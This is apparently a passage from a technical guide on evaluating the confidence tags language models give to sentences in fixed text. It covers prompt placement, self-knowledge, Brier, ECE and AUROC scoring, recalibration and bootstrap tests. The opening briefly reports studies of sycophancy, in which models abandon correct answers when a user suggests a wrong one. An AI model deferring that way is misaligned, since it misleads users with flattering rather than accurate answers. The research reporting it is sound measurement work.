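Models often defer to users, a tendency known as sycophancy, so they might be more confident in answers that appear in the user's turn. In experiments from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user suggested a wrong answer. LLaMA 2 had the largest drop, and GPT-4 was the most resistant of the models tested.

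Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite pattern, but their user did not express a belief. The user's turn gave a question and an answer, then asked for the answer to be rated. Both results can be right, since a model may be more critical of a text that a user supplies for checking, but less critical if the user also claims the text is true.

Models also tend to stick to an answer when the conversation shows that they gave it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave it advice, supposedly from another model, and let it choose again. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the conversation showed its first answer, and 32.5% of the time when the researchers replaced that answer with "xx".

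Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested whether models point out an error more often when it seems to come from outside. They inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other versions, they also repeated the claim, character for character, in a user message, a software tool's output, or a block labelled "memory".

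The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. In 10 of these, at least one outside label significantly increased how often the model explicitly rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. On logic puzzles, for example, Llama 3.3 70B never rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but rejected it 93% of the time when a user message repeated it.

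Repetition alone doesn't explain the increase. When Chen and colleagues repeated the claim inside the reasoning of Qwen2.5-72B, the rejection rate rose by only 7 points. The rate also depended on how the copy was formatted. On arithmetic problems, the same model rejected 17% of the claims when there was no copy, 33% when the copy was in square brackets, and 70% when it was in the memory block. Even the marks around a frozen text should therefore be the same for every tagger.

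The final answers barely became more accurate, because the models had often already corrected the error without mentioning it. Placement can change a model's stated assessment of a claim without changing its ability to reach the right answer. The main experiments also used only wrong claims, so they don't show whether the models became better at telling true claims from false ones or just more critical. A tagger that gave lower confidence to everything in the user's turn would also reject more errors.

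Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, varied real and apparent authorship separately. They found that models were most lenient towards material in the assistant's turn when they had actually produced it, and that a written statement about who produced it made little difference. Tests that use a fixed text by another model may therefore understate how much a model favours its own work.

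### Which placement to use

To compare models as checkers of finished text, an evaluator should put the frozen text in the user's turn, where someone who wanted it checked would paste it. The prompt should describe the text neutrally, for example as "the following text", and leave out the author's name. It should also avoid phrases such as "I think this is right", which could make the model defer to the user. This placement also works with services that do not accept prepared replies.

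Putting the text in the assistant's turn comes closer to how a model rates text while writing it. Iterative tagging in the LoVeC comparison does this, so its scores include any effect of apparent authorship. If a tagger was trained in that format, the main test should use it too. An additional test with the text in the user's turn can then show how much the tagger depends on its training format.

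To measure the effect of apparent authorship alone, the evaluator needs to use both placements and ask exactly the same question in each. The question can refer to "the text" but not to "your answer", which doesn't fit both placements.

Whatever the purpose, every text in a comparison needs the same placement. Suppose an evaluator leaves each model's own text in the assistant's turn but puts other models' texts in the user's turn. If the models then give their own text higher tags, the evaluator can't tell whether they recognised their work or reacted to the turn it was in.

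### Does a model judge its own answers better?

A model's self-knowledge could come from the process of writing. While writing a date, for example, a model may have given almost the same probability to several other dates. If it could use such information later, it should judge its own answers better than another equally knowledgeable model could judge them.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) looked for this advantage. They had Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B answer MMLU questions in free-form text, and a separate model graded the answers. They then trained each model to predict which of its own answers were correct and, separately, which of the other model's were. Each training set had about 10,000 graded answers and each test set about 3,500. The table shows the AUROCs.

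| Author of the answers | Qwen as tagger | Llama as tagger |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.838 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.875 | 0.788 |

Qwen judged Llama's answers better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answered 83.5% of the MMLU questions correctly, to Llama's 78.3%. A tagger that can answer a question correctly can compare its own answer with the one it is judging, and needs no information about how the author produced that answer.

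To remove this advantage, Xiao and colleagues showed the tagger only the question and had it predict whether a given model would answer correctly. For Qwen's answers, the AUROC was 0.763 with Qwen as the tagger and 0.732 with Llama. For Llama's answers, it was 0.753 with Qwen and 0.747 with Llama. Llama therefore predicted its own success no better than Qwen did, even when Qwen could not check Llama's answers against its own knowledge.

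Training might have hidden information that the models had before, so Xiao and colleagues also tested five smaller models without training, each on its own answers and those of the other four. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model's answers. On Mistral-7B's answers, for example, its AUROC was 0.844, compared with 0.633 for Mistral-7B itself. Qwen3-8B's lowest AUROC, 0.794, was on its own answers.

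Learning from other models' mistakes can even help a model judge its own work. When Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on its own graded answers, it judged its new answers with an AUROC of 0.835. Training it on graded answers from eight models, including itself, raised the AUROC to 0.867. The larger training set had about eight times as many examples, which may account for some of the improvement. But most of those examples came from other models, so much of what Qwen3-8B learned must apply across models.

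A trained tagger can also use an author's track record. The prompts for the eight-model version included the author's name. In a test with only the chosen option visible, leaving out the name lowered accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%. If an evaluator names the author of a frozen text, a tagger that has learned how reliable that author is may have an advantage over taggers that haven't.

### An advantage where models disagree

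Similar models get mostly the same questions right and wrong, so one model can predict whether another will answer correctly from its own chance of success. This overlap could hide self-knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) therefore looked separately at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

They recorded a model's internal activations after it had read a question and before it wrote an answer, rather than asking it for its confidence. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these activations whether the answer would be correct. For each target model, they compared a probe trained on its own activations with probes trained on the activations of other models that had read the same questions.

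The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The models agreed in correctness on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics questions. Over all questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. On factual questions where the models disagreed, a model's own activations did better than any other model's in all nine combinations of three target models and three sets of questions. On mathematics questions, they gave no advantage even when the models disagreed.

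The factual advantage was small. After the researchers added the larger Qwen-3-32B, it was 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, two of the three factual question sets. On the third, Mintaka, it was statistically significant for only one of the four target models. The advantage was near zero in the early layers of the three main models and grew in later ones. Ashuach and colleagues think the advantage reflects each model's retrieval of facts from memory, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends more on the problem itself.

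Selecting disagreements makes the task unusually hard for the other models' probes. Suppose Llama's activations show that Llama is likely to answer a question correctly. Across all questions, this is a good reason to expect that Gemma will too. Among disagreements, Gemma fails whenever Llama succeeds, so the same information is a reason to expect Gemma to fail. The results are therefore better evidence that self-knowledge exists than of how much it would help on ordinary questions.

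A signal in a model's activations also does not necessarily affect the numerical confidence tag it produces. The probes received only questions, whereas a tagger receives a finished claim and can check it against its factual knowledge. The two studies suggest that self-knowledge has little or no effect on the scores in most comparisons of tags on frozen text. Differences in factual knowledge probably matter more.

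Models may have other information about themselves. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, showed observer models another model's decision on a case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and asked them to predict its decision on a similar case. The model's own explanation helped the observers more than explanations from other models that had made the same decision, even when those models were stronger. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), however, reports that a model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour no better than answers from a group of other models did. Both studies tested predictions of a model's behaviour, so neither establishes whether a model can recognise its own factual errors.

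### Frozen text rewards factual knowledge

Freezing the text removes the base-rate problem of free generation, but a tagger can still score well by knowing more facts. Suppose two taggers rate a text in which half of the claims are true. One knows the truth of 80% of the claims, and the other knows the truth of 40%. Each gives 1 to claims it knows are true, 0 to claims it knows are false, and 0.5 to the rest, half of which are true.

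Both taggers are perfectly calibrated, and both recognise exactly which claims they don't know. They pay no penalty on known claims and $0.5^2 = 0.25$ on each unknown one, so their Brier scores are

$$0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.05 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.15.$$

The entire difference comes from knowledge. Both taggers have a Brier score reliability of 0 and uncertainty of 0.25, but resolution is 0.20 for the tagger that knows more and 0.10 for the other.

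A third tagger can also judge 80% of the claims correctly but assigns 0.9 to all the others. Its mean penalty on those other claims is $0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.5 \times 0.81 = 0.41$.

| Claims known | Tag on unknown claims | Brier | ECE | AUROC | Brier on unknown claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.9 | 0.082 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.41 |

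The third tagger's confidence is much too high whenever it lacks the answer. Its overall Brier score and AUROC are still better than those of the tagger that has the answers to 40% of the claims and is well calibrated on the rest.

Whether this is a problem depends on the purpose. A reader who wants to find errors in a text benefits from a tagger that knows more, however it gained that knowledge. But a developer who wants to know whether a training method made a model better at recognizing what it doesn't know could mistake extra knowledge for that improvement.

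### Separating knowledge from judgment

The simplest solution is to compare versions of the same base model, as in the LoVeC experiments. These versions learned most of their facts from the same initial training, so a difference in their scores is more likely to come from how they assign confidence. Later training can still add facts or make existing knowledge easier to use, but an evaluator can check for this by asking each version factual questions related to the text.

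This check also works for unrelated models. The evaluator turns each claim into a question that doesn't reveal the answer and puts it to every tagger without showing the text. For example, the claim that a factory closed in 1987 becomes "When did the factory close?" Asking several times helps to separate knowledge from lucky guesses. The evaluator can then score the tags separately for claims whose questions the tagger answered correctly and for the rest.

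However, the taggers don't all have the same unknown claims, and one tagger's set may be harder than another's. A fair comparison needs claims that none of the taggers knows. In the example of the taggers that know 80% and 40% of the claims, if what one knows is independent of what the other knows, this leaves $0.2 \times 0.6 = 12\%$ of the claims, or 120 out of 1,000. The evaluator may therefore need a much larger text than for an overall score.

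A model that can't recall a fact may still recognise it. For example, it may not know when a factory closed but find 1987 more plausible than 1887 because of what the factory made. A good tagger could then give useful tags, rather than 0.5 throughout, to claims counted as unknown in this test.

Claims for which only one tagger has the relevant fact are useful too. If the taggers' knowledge is independent, only the 80% tagger would have the fact for 48% of the claims, and only the 40% tagger would have it for 8%. In each group, the evaluator can check whether the tagger without the fact lowers its confidence. The overall score mixes these claims with the 32% for which both taggers have the fact, where neither makes a mistake.

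The evaluator should choose these groups from the answers to the separate questions, not from the tags. Choosing claims because two taggers gave them different tags would select for extreme tags, including some that are extreme by chance. Even when the groups are chosen properly, the results cover an unusual part of the text, so they can help explain the main score but should not replace it.

### Crossing authors with taggers

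None of these methods directly tests whether a model judges its own text better. A direct test requires every model in the comparison to write a text and tag every text, with the same placement throughout. Suppose Models A and B do this and get the following AUROCs.

| Author of the text | A as tagger | B as tagger |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.82 | 0.76 |

A is the better tagger by 0.06 on both texts, and A's text is easier by 0.02 for both taggers. Comparing each model on its own text would show a gap of 0.84 − 0.76 = 0.08, which is the sum of these two differences.

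Parts of the table can suggest self-knowledge that isn't there. A does better on its own text than on B's, but so does B. A also judges its own text better than B judges it, but A is just as far ahead on B's text. To find out whether the models have an advantage on their own text, the evaluator has to compare the average of the two own-text scores with the average of the other two:

$$\frac{0.84+0.76}{2} - \frac{0.82+0.78}{2} = 0.80 - 0.80 = 0.$$

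For $n$ models, let $S_{ij}$ be the score of tagger $i$ on the text by author $j$. The average own-text advantage is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} S_{ii} \;-\; \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} S_{ij}.$$

Every model appears equally often as tagger and as author in both averages, so a constant advantage for a strong tagger or an easy text cancels out. The same calculation works for Brier scores, where the uncertainty term also cancels, but a negative result then means an advantage.

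In Xiao and colleagues' results, neither the trained Qwen and Llama models nor the five untrained models did better on their own answers. The formula gives 0.813 − 0.830 = −0.017 for the trained models' AUROCs and 0.685 − 0.694 = −0.009 for the untrained models'.

Mistral-7B's answers were easier for all five models to judge. Its AUROC was 0.633 on its own answers and at most 0.553 on any other model's, and the other four models also got their highest AUROCs on Mistral's answers. Without the full table, Mistral's result could be mistaken for self-knowledge.

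The cancellation is exact only if a text that is 0.02 easier for one tagger is 0.02 easier for every tagger. This can't hold near the ends of the scale. A tagger with an AUROC of 0.99 on a hard text can gain at most 0.01 on an easy one, while a weaker tagger may gain much more. Using texts of similar difficulty and subject matter reduces this problem.

With two models, the design also can't show which one has the advantage. If B had scored 0.80 on its own text instead of 0.76, $\Delta$ would be 0.02. Each model could be gaining 0.02 on its own text, or B could be gaining 0.04 and A nothing. Estimating each model's advantage separately requires at least three models. With 500 claims per text, three models require 1,500 truth labels and 4,500 tags.

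## Scoring the tags and testing differences

Once every tagger has rated the whole text, the evaluator must choose the scores and test whether any difference between taggers is larger than chance would produce. Three rows from the LoVeC comparison show why one score is not enough. All three taggers rated the same answers to the WildHallu questions. LUQ is a sampling method that generates further answers to each question and measures how well they agree with the text.

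| Tagger | Brier | ECE-M | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama-3-8B | 0.108 | 0.060 | 0.091 |
| LUQ | 0.145 | 0.215 | 0.568 |
| GRPO-trained Llama-3-8B | 0.057 | 0.025 | 0.570 |

The untrained model beats LUQ on the Brier score and on ECE-M, a calibration error for partly true sentences, but its tags barely rank the sentences by accuracy. A reader who checked its lowest-rated sentences first would find errors little faster than by checking at random. LUQ ranks the sentences as well as the GRPO-trained model does, but its scores are far from the truth labels.

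Some researchers report only a ranking score. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC alone, on the grounds that models often misuse the confidence scale. A ranking score is enough for deciding which sentences to check first, but not for software that flags every sentence tagged below 0.8, because those flags depend on the tags' actual values. An evaluator should therefore report the Brier score, a calibration error and a ranking score, which can be AUROC for true-or-false labels or Spearman correlation for graded ones.

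### Calibration error for partly true sentences

ECE-M comes from Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*. They point out that one confidence score for a long answer is ambiguous. A score of 70% could mean a 70% chance that the answer is entirely correct, or certainty that it is 70% correct. In their method, the model instead gives a probability for each level of correctness. The evaluator calculates an ordinary ECE for each level $s$ and weights it by how often that level occurs:

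$$\text{ECE-M} = \sum_{s} P(y=s)\,\text{ECE}(s).$$

Suppose 20% of sentences are false, 30% are half true and 50% are true, and a tagger always gives these levels probabilities of 10%, 20% and 70%. The errors for the three levels are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, so ECE-M is $0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.15$. The formula does not account for the distance between levels, so mistaking a true sentence for a half-true one scores no better than mistaking it for a false one. Huang and colleagues also report a correlation for this reason.

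The taggers in the LoVeC comparison give only one number per sentence, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain how they calculated ECE-M from it. Zhang and colleagues' earlier paper on atomic claims has a version of ECE-M that works with single tags. It uses the ordinary ECE formula but replaces the share of true statements in each bin with the mean label.

This version doesn't distinguish a mixture of true and false sentences from a set of partly true ones. If a tagger gives ten sentences 0.7 and their mean label is 0.6, the error is 0.1 whether six are true and four are false or all ten have a label of 0.6. The Brier score is 0.25 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. Anyone publishing an ECE-M should say which version they used.

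### What a constant tagger would score

The untrained model's good scores look less impressive next to those of a tagger that gives every sentence the same number. As with true-or-false labels, the best constant is the mean label, and its Brier score is the variance of the labels, $\text{Var}(y)$. The LoVeC comparison has no such baseline, but the published scores put a limit on it. If $r$ is the ordinary correlation between a tagger's tags and the labels, even the best straight-line conversion of the tags leaves an error of $(1-r^2)\,\text{Var}(y)$. The tagger's actual Brier score can't be lower than that. If $r$ is about as weak for the untrained model as its Spearman correlation,

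$$\text{Var}(y) \le \frac{0.108}{1-0.091^2} \approx 0.109.$$

A constant tag would therefore score about 0.11 or better, which beats LUQ's 0.145 and roughly matches the untrained model, even though the tag carries no information about individual sentences. Its calibration error would be zero in the single-tag version of ECE-M.

Every comparison should include a constant tagger, set to the mean label of other passages so that it doesn't depend on the test labels. If the comparison includes trained versions of a model, it should also have a row for the untrained model. These two rows show how much of a good score any tagger would get on the same text, and how much the model could do before training.

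A less obvious baseline accounts for the difficulty of each subject but ignores what the text claims about it. *Calibration Is Not Enough* simulates this with 100,000 questions and ten answers to each. The chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, and the tagger labels every answer with the exact chance for its question. Its ECE is 0.01, its Brier score is 0.17 and its AUROC is 0.83, although it can't distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

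On a frozen text, a tagger could give low tags to every sentence about an obscure chemist and high tags to every sentence about a famous actor. An evaluator can check for this by calculating a second AUROC that compares each true sentence only with false sentences from the same passage. A tagger that judges only the subject would score 0.5.

### Narrow ranges and tied tags

Models use different parts of the confidence scale, and these differences can be larger than any connection between confidence and accuracy. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models the same three handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The models had to match the answers to their writers, aged 17, 28 and 45, and give their confidence in each match from 0 to 100. Five were at or near the frontier in mid-2026, and the sixth, GPT-4o, was an older reference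 point.

| Model | Mean confidence | Standard deviation | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.4 | 12.6 | −0.02 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67.7 | 7.0 | 0.12 |
| Grok 4.5 | 73.3 | 8.0 | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 84.6 | 7.6 | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 88.0 | 5.2 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.3 | 5.7 | −0.14 |

Lee concludes that stated confidence is a much better guide to which model gave it than to whether the match is right. The table supports this. With every model weighted equally, differences between the models' means account for about 61% of the variance in confidence. Within any one model, correctness accounts for at most 7.5% of it. When the answers came with no description of their source, DeepSeek V4 averaged 88% confidence and was right 23% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 averaged 67% and was right 94% of the time.

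However, the task was unusual because the models rated their own matches rather than the truth of given statements, and the youngest writer's answer was the most formal of the three. A model that associates formal writing with age may be most confident where it is wrong. The correlations could be quite different on an encyclopaedic text.

A narrow range of tags makes a correlation harder to detect, as Lee notes for DeepSeek V4, but closely spaced tags can still rank sentences well, and an evaluator can spread them out afterwards. No conversion rule can separate tied tags, because it gives sentences with the same tag the same result.

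Suppose a text has 80 true and 20 false statements, and a tagger gives 10 out of 10 to all but six of them. The six, one true and five false, get a 7. Of the 1,600 true-false pairs, 395 are in the right order, 15 are in the wrong order and 1,190 are ties, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{395 + 0.5 \times 1{,}190}{1{,}600} = 0.62.$$

All of the advantage over chance comes from six statements. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found the same pattern in small open models, which put 87% to 97% of their ratings at the top of the scale. Their AUROCs, from 0.53 to 0.68, depended on the remaining 3% to 13% of ratings.

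Ties also limit where a reader can set the threshold between sentences to trust and sentences to check. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026), written confidence scores took at most 12 distinct values, while scores based on the probabilities of the digits took at least 630. Using the probabilities raised AUROC by only 0.009, but on one task, reaching 98% accuracy required rejecting 28.1% of answers instead of 39.7%. Alongside AUROC, an evaluator should report the number of distinct tags, the share of statements with the most common tag and the share of true-false pairs that tie.

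### Recalibrating on other passages

A poor Brier score can mean that a tagger has little information or that it uses the scale badly. Recalibration helps distinguish these causes. The evaluator uses labelled passages outside the test set to estimate how often statements with each tag are true, then converts the test tags accordingly.

Recalibration would distinguish the two taggers in the Stiff Person Syndrome example that had nearly the same Brier score. On a large text with the same pattern, it would convert one tagger's constant 9s to two thirds, for a Brier score of 0.222. It would convert the other tagger's 10s for true sentences to 1 and its 9s for false sentences to 0, for a perfect score of 0.

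There are three common methods. *Temperature scaling* has one parameter and moves all tags towards 0.5 or away from it. *Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters,

$$c' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(ac+b)}},$$

and *isotonic regression* fits a series of steps that never go down. In *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026), isotonic regression improved the ECE of 23,391 candidate answers to mathematics problems from 0.278 to 0.008 and the Brier score from 0.302 to 0.208. AUROC stayed at 0.72. The confidence scores had overstated the chance of being correct, but they were no better at ranking answers after the repair than before it.

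Temperature scaling is too limited for a very overconfident tagger because it can't move a tag from above 0.5 to below it. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), temperature scaling reduced the ECE of Gemma3-1B on a set of science questions from 0.687 to 0.262, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. Isotonic regression can also correct such a tagger, but it merged an average of 20 confidence levels into five, creating new ties. Platt scaling is the better default for a few hundred labelled sentences.

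Recalibration would probably change the comparison between LUQ and the trained models. On all three question sets that Zhang and colleagues used, LUQ's Spearman correlation is within 0.01 of the GRPO version's, but its Brier score is 1.5 to 2.5 times as high. If LUQ's Pearson correlation with the WildHallu labels is about 0.57, like its Spearman correlation, the best straight-line conversion would give it a Brier score of at most $(1-0.568^2) \times 0.109 \approx 0.074$. That is half its published score and much closer to the GRPO version's 0.057. Unlike LUQ, the trained models had already learned from WildHallu labels how to use the scale.

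The evaluator can fit the curve on half of the passages, convert the tags in the other half, and then swap the halves. Each passage should stay whole, since sentences about the same subject are too similar to serve as independent test data. The evaluator needs to use the same method and split for every tagger.

The raw scores still belong in the results because they show what a reader would get without any labelled data. A correction may also work less well on a different kind of text. *VERDICT* (2026), a study of confidence in data extracted from documents, fitted a temperature on 100 labelled items from each new setting. ECE improved in all eight settings, but remained between 0.069 and 0.354, compared with 0.026 to 0.053 on familiar material.

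After recalibration, the Brier score is more useful to compare than ECE, because isotonic regression produces a low ECE almost automatically, even for a tagger with no information. AUROC should come from the raw tags, since a strictly increasing recalibration curve can't change it and *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) found that fitted corrections sometimes lowered it.

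### Comparing two taggers sentence by sentence

Because both taggers rate the same sentences, an evaluator can compare them on each one. For taggers A and B, the difference in penalty on sentence $i$ is

$$d_i = (c_i^A-y_i)^2 - (c_i^B-y_i)^2,$$

and the mean of these differences is the difference between the Brier scores. Some sentences are hard for both taggers, and taking the difference removes much of this shared difficulty. If the penalties have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of the mean difference over $N$ independent sentences is

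$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}{N}}.$$

With 600 sentences, standard deviations of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.6, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.0073. Treating the two sets of penalties as unrelated would give 0.0115. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls this improvement "free" because it requires no extra data. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that, in 40 comparisons of open models, the paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as the unpaired one.

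But sentences from one passage aren't independent. If tagger A knows more than B about a particular chemist, A will probably do better on several sentences about that chemist. Let $m$ be the number of sentences per passage and $\rho_w$ the correlation between the differences $d_i$ within a passage. The text then carries as much information as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho_w}$$

independent sentences. With six sentences per passage, about the average in WildHallu, and a correlation of 0.2, 600 sentences carry the information of $600/(1+5\times0.2) = 300$. The standard error rises from 0.0073 to 0.0103. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.029 here.

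The correlation varies widely between evaluations. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) has six comparisons for each shared set of background papers, and allowing for this widened its intervals by 11% to 27%. By the formula above, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05 to 0.12. In Miller's data, the standard error for one set of reading-comprehension questions tripled after he allowed for questions about the same passage. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) is an extreme case. It has about 45 questions for each maintenance rule and a correlation of 0.9, so all its questions together provide only as much information as about 130 independent ones. An evaluator should therefore estimate the correlation from the data or use a method that allows for it automatically.

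### A small paired bootstrap

The bootstrap, one such method, draws new samples from the evaluator's own passages and measures how much the result changes. Suppose two taggers have rated four passages of six sentences each.

| Passage | Brier, A | Brier, B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.08 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.11 | −0.02 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Mean | 0.13 | 0.16 | −0.03 |

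The evaluator draws four passages at random, allowing repeats, and averages their differences. If the draw is passages 1, 4, 4 and 2, the average is $(-0.08+0.02+0.02-0.04)/4 = -0.02$. With only four passages, there are $4^4 = 256$ equally likely draws, so we can compute the average for every one. Tagger A has the better score in 241 draws, B in nine, and they tie in six. Leaving out the lowest and highest 2.5% of the averages gives a 95% interval from −0.065 to 0.005. The interval includes zero, so these four passages don't establish that A is better.

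With more passages, a computer draws several thousand random samples instead. If passages differ in length, the evaluator should pool the sentences in each sample before calculating the scores. The same procedure works for AUROC and Spearman correlation, which are not averages over sentences. The evaluator calculates both taggers' scores on every sample and takes the difference. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software for paired tests and for resampling whole groups.

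Four passages are far too few in practice, even with the right method. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) checked the false-positive rate of its tests, which was meant to be 5%. Resampling individual items gave 38% to 46%. Resampling whole groups reduced the rate to between 8.5% and 8.8%, which is still too high, as can happen when groups are few or unequal in size. A variant called the wild-cluster bootstrap came close to 5%.

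Testing many pairs of taggers also produces false positives. In simulations of four equally good models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) found at least one "significant" difference 19% of the time. Dividing the 5% threshold by six, the number of pairs, lowered the rate to 4%. The Holm correction gives the same protection and detects more real differences.

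Zhang and colleagues give no intervals for the LoVeC results. The WildHallu test set has 792 answers, or nearly 5,000 sentences, so the gap of 0.088 between LUQ and the GRPO version is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap of 0.003 between the GRPO and DPO versions is too small to tell from those scores alone which is better.

### The number of false statements

A large text can still give an imprecise AUROC if it contains few errors. For each false statement, let $v_j$ be the share of true statements that the tagger ranks above it, with ties counting half. AUROC is the average of these shares over the $n_0$ false statements. If there are many more true statements than false ones, and the statements are independent, its standard error is approximately

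$$\text{SE}(\text{AUROC}) \approx \frac{\text{SD}(v)}{\sqrt{n_0}}.$$

Suppose the standard deviation of $v$ is 0.25. In a text of 1,000 statements with 20 false ones, the standard error is 0.056, so a 95% interval extends about 0.11 in each direction. Adding 1,000 more true statements would hardly change the standard error. With 100 false statements, it falls to 0.025.

The Brier score has a similar limit when taggers differ mainly on the errors. If A and B give the same tags to true statements but A gives 0.3 to false ones and B gives 0.6, their penalties differ by 0.27 on each false statement. In a text that is 95% true, the average difference is only 0.0135, and all of it comes from the false statements. Errors also tend to cluster in passages on obscure subjects, so an evaluator should report both the number of false statements and the number of passages that contain them.

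### Editing the frozen text

An evaluator can test what a tagger is responding to by editing copies of some sentences after the main comparison, because scores on an unchanged text don't show this. The tag should stay about the same if a paraphrase keeps the meaning, and fall if an edit makes a true sentence false.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* defines three properties. *Robustness* means confidence stays the same when only the wording of the prompt changes. *Stability* means confidence stays the same across answers with the same meaning, and *sensitivity* means it changes when the meaning of the answer changes. The study measures stability as one minus the average standard deviation of confidence among equivalent answers. It measures sensitivity as how much further apart confidence scores are for answers with different meanings than for equivalent answers.

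The researchers tested ten confidence methods with 11 models on short factual questions. When models stated their confidence in words or numbers, stability was 1.00 on science questions and 0.98 on questions about entities of varying popularity, but sensitivity was only 0.03 and 0.07, respectively. P(True) was somewhat more sensitive, at 0.18 and 0.25. High stability alone doesn't show that a method works, because a tagger that gives every answer the same tag has perfect stability and zero sensitivity.

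This measure of sensitivity counts a change in either direction, so a tagger could get a good score by becoming more confident in wrong answers. A frozen text allows a stricter test because the evaluator knows which version is true. Let $c_i$ be the tag for a true sentence, $c_i^{\text{para}}$ the tag for its paraphrase and $c_i^{\text{false}}$ the tag for a version with one fact changed. Over $n$ edited sentences, the two quantities to compare are

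$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|c_i-c_i^{\text{para}}\bigr| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(c_i-c_i^{\text{false}}\bigr).$$

A tag should barely change when a sentence is reworded and should fall a lot when an error is introduced. Suppose a tagger gives 0.8 to the true sentence "The factory closed in 1987", 0.7 to the reworded "The factory shut down in 1987" and 0.7 to the false "The factory closed in 1978". Changing the date has no more effect than changing the verb, so the fall to 0.7 is no evidence that the tagger detected the error. The evaluator can also correct false sentences and check that their tags rise.

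A tagger that can't supply the year the factory closed has no basis for tagging 1987 higher than 1978, so giving both the same moderate tag is reasonable. The evaluator should therefore report results separately for facts that the tagger can supply when asked without seeing the text. If it can supply the date but gives both sentences 0.8, it is not using that information in its tags.

The evaluator should change only the chosen sentence and keep the rest of the passage, the prompt and any earlier tags the same. Someone must also check that each paraphrase keeps the original meaning and that each changed fact is false. Several versions of one sentence don't count as independent evidence, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples each question together with all its paraphrases. On a frozen text, the evaluator can resample whole passages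 with all their edited versions, as in the main test.

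## What fixed text cannot show about free generation

A model that does well on frozen text may do less well when it tags its own writing, and the reverse can also happen. The LoVeC experiments tested the same trained models both ways, and the model that did better on one test did not always do better on the other.

### The same models in both settings

Zhang and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train each base model, Llama or Gemma, to imitate its own earlier answers with the fact-checker's ratings inserted as tags. They then trained it for one more round with SFT, GRPO or DPO, producing three versions of each model. All training used WildHallu questions. The tests used other WildHallu questions and two more sets: Bios, which covers 183 people on Wikipedia, and PopQA, which covers people, cities, films and companies.

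The table shows the Spearman correlation between tags and labels, first on fixed text written by the untrained base model, then on each version's own answers.

| Base model | Questions | SFT | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | WildHallu | 0.511 → 0.588 | 0.570 → 0.631 | 0.604 → 0.621 |
| Llama | Bios | 0.560 → 0.589 | 0.647 → 0.687 | 0.656 → 0.674 |
| Llama | PopQA | 0.527 → 0.526 | 0.628 → 0.630 | 0.631 → 0.626 |
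| Gemma | WildHallu | 0.361 → 0.572 | 0.522 → 0.561 | 0.518 → 0.552 |
| Gemma | Bios | 0.549 → 0.706 | 0.724 → 0.726 | 0.752 → 0.703 |
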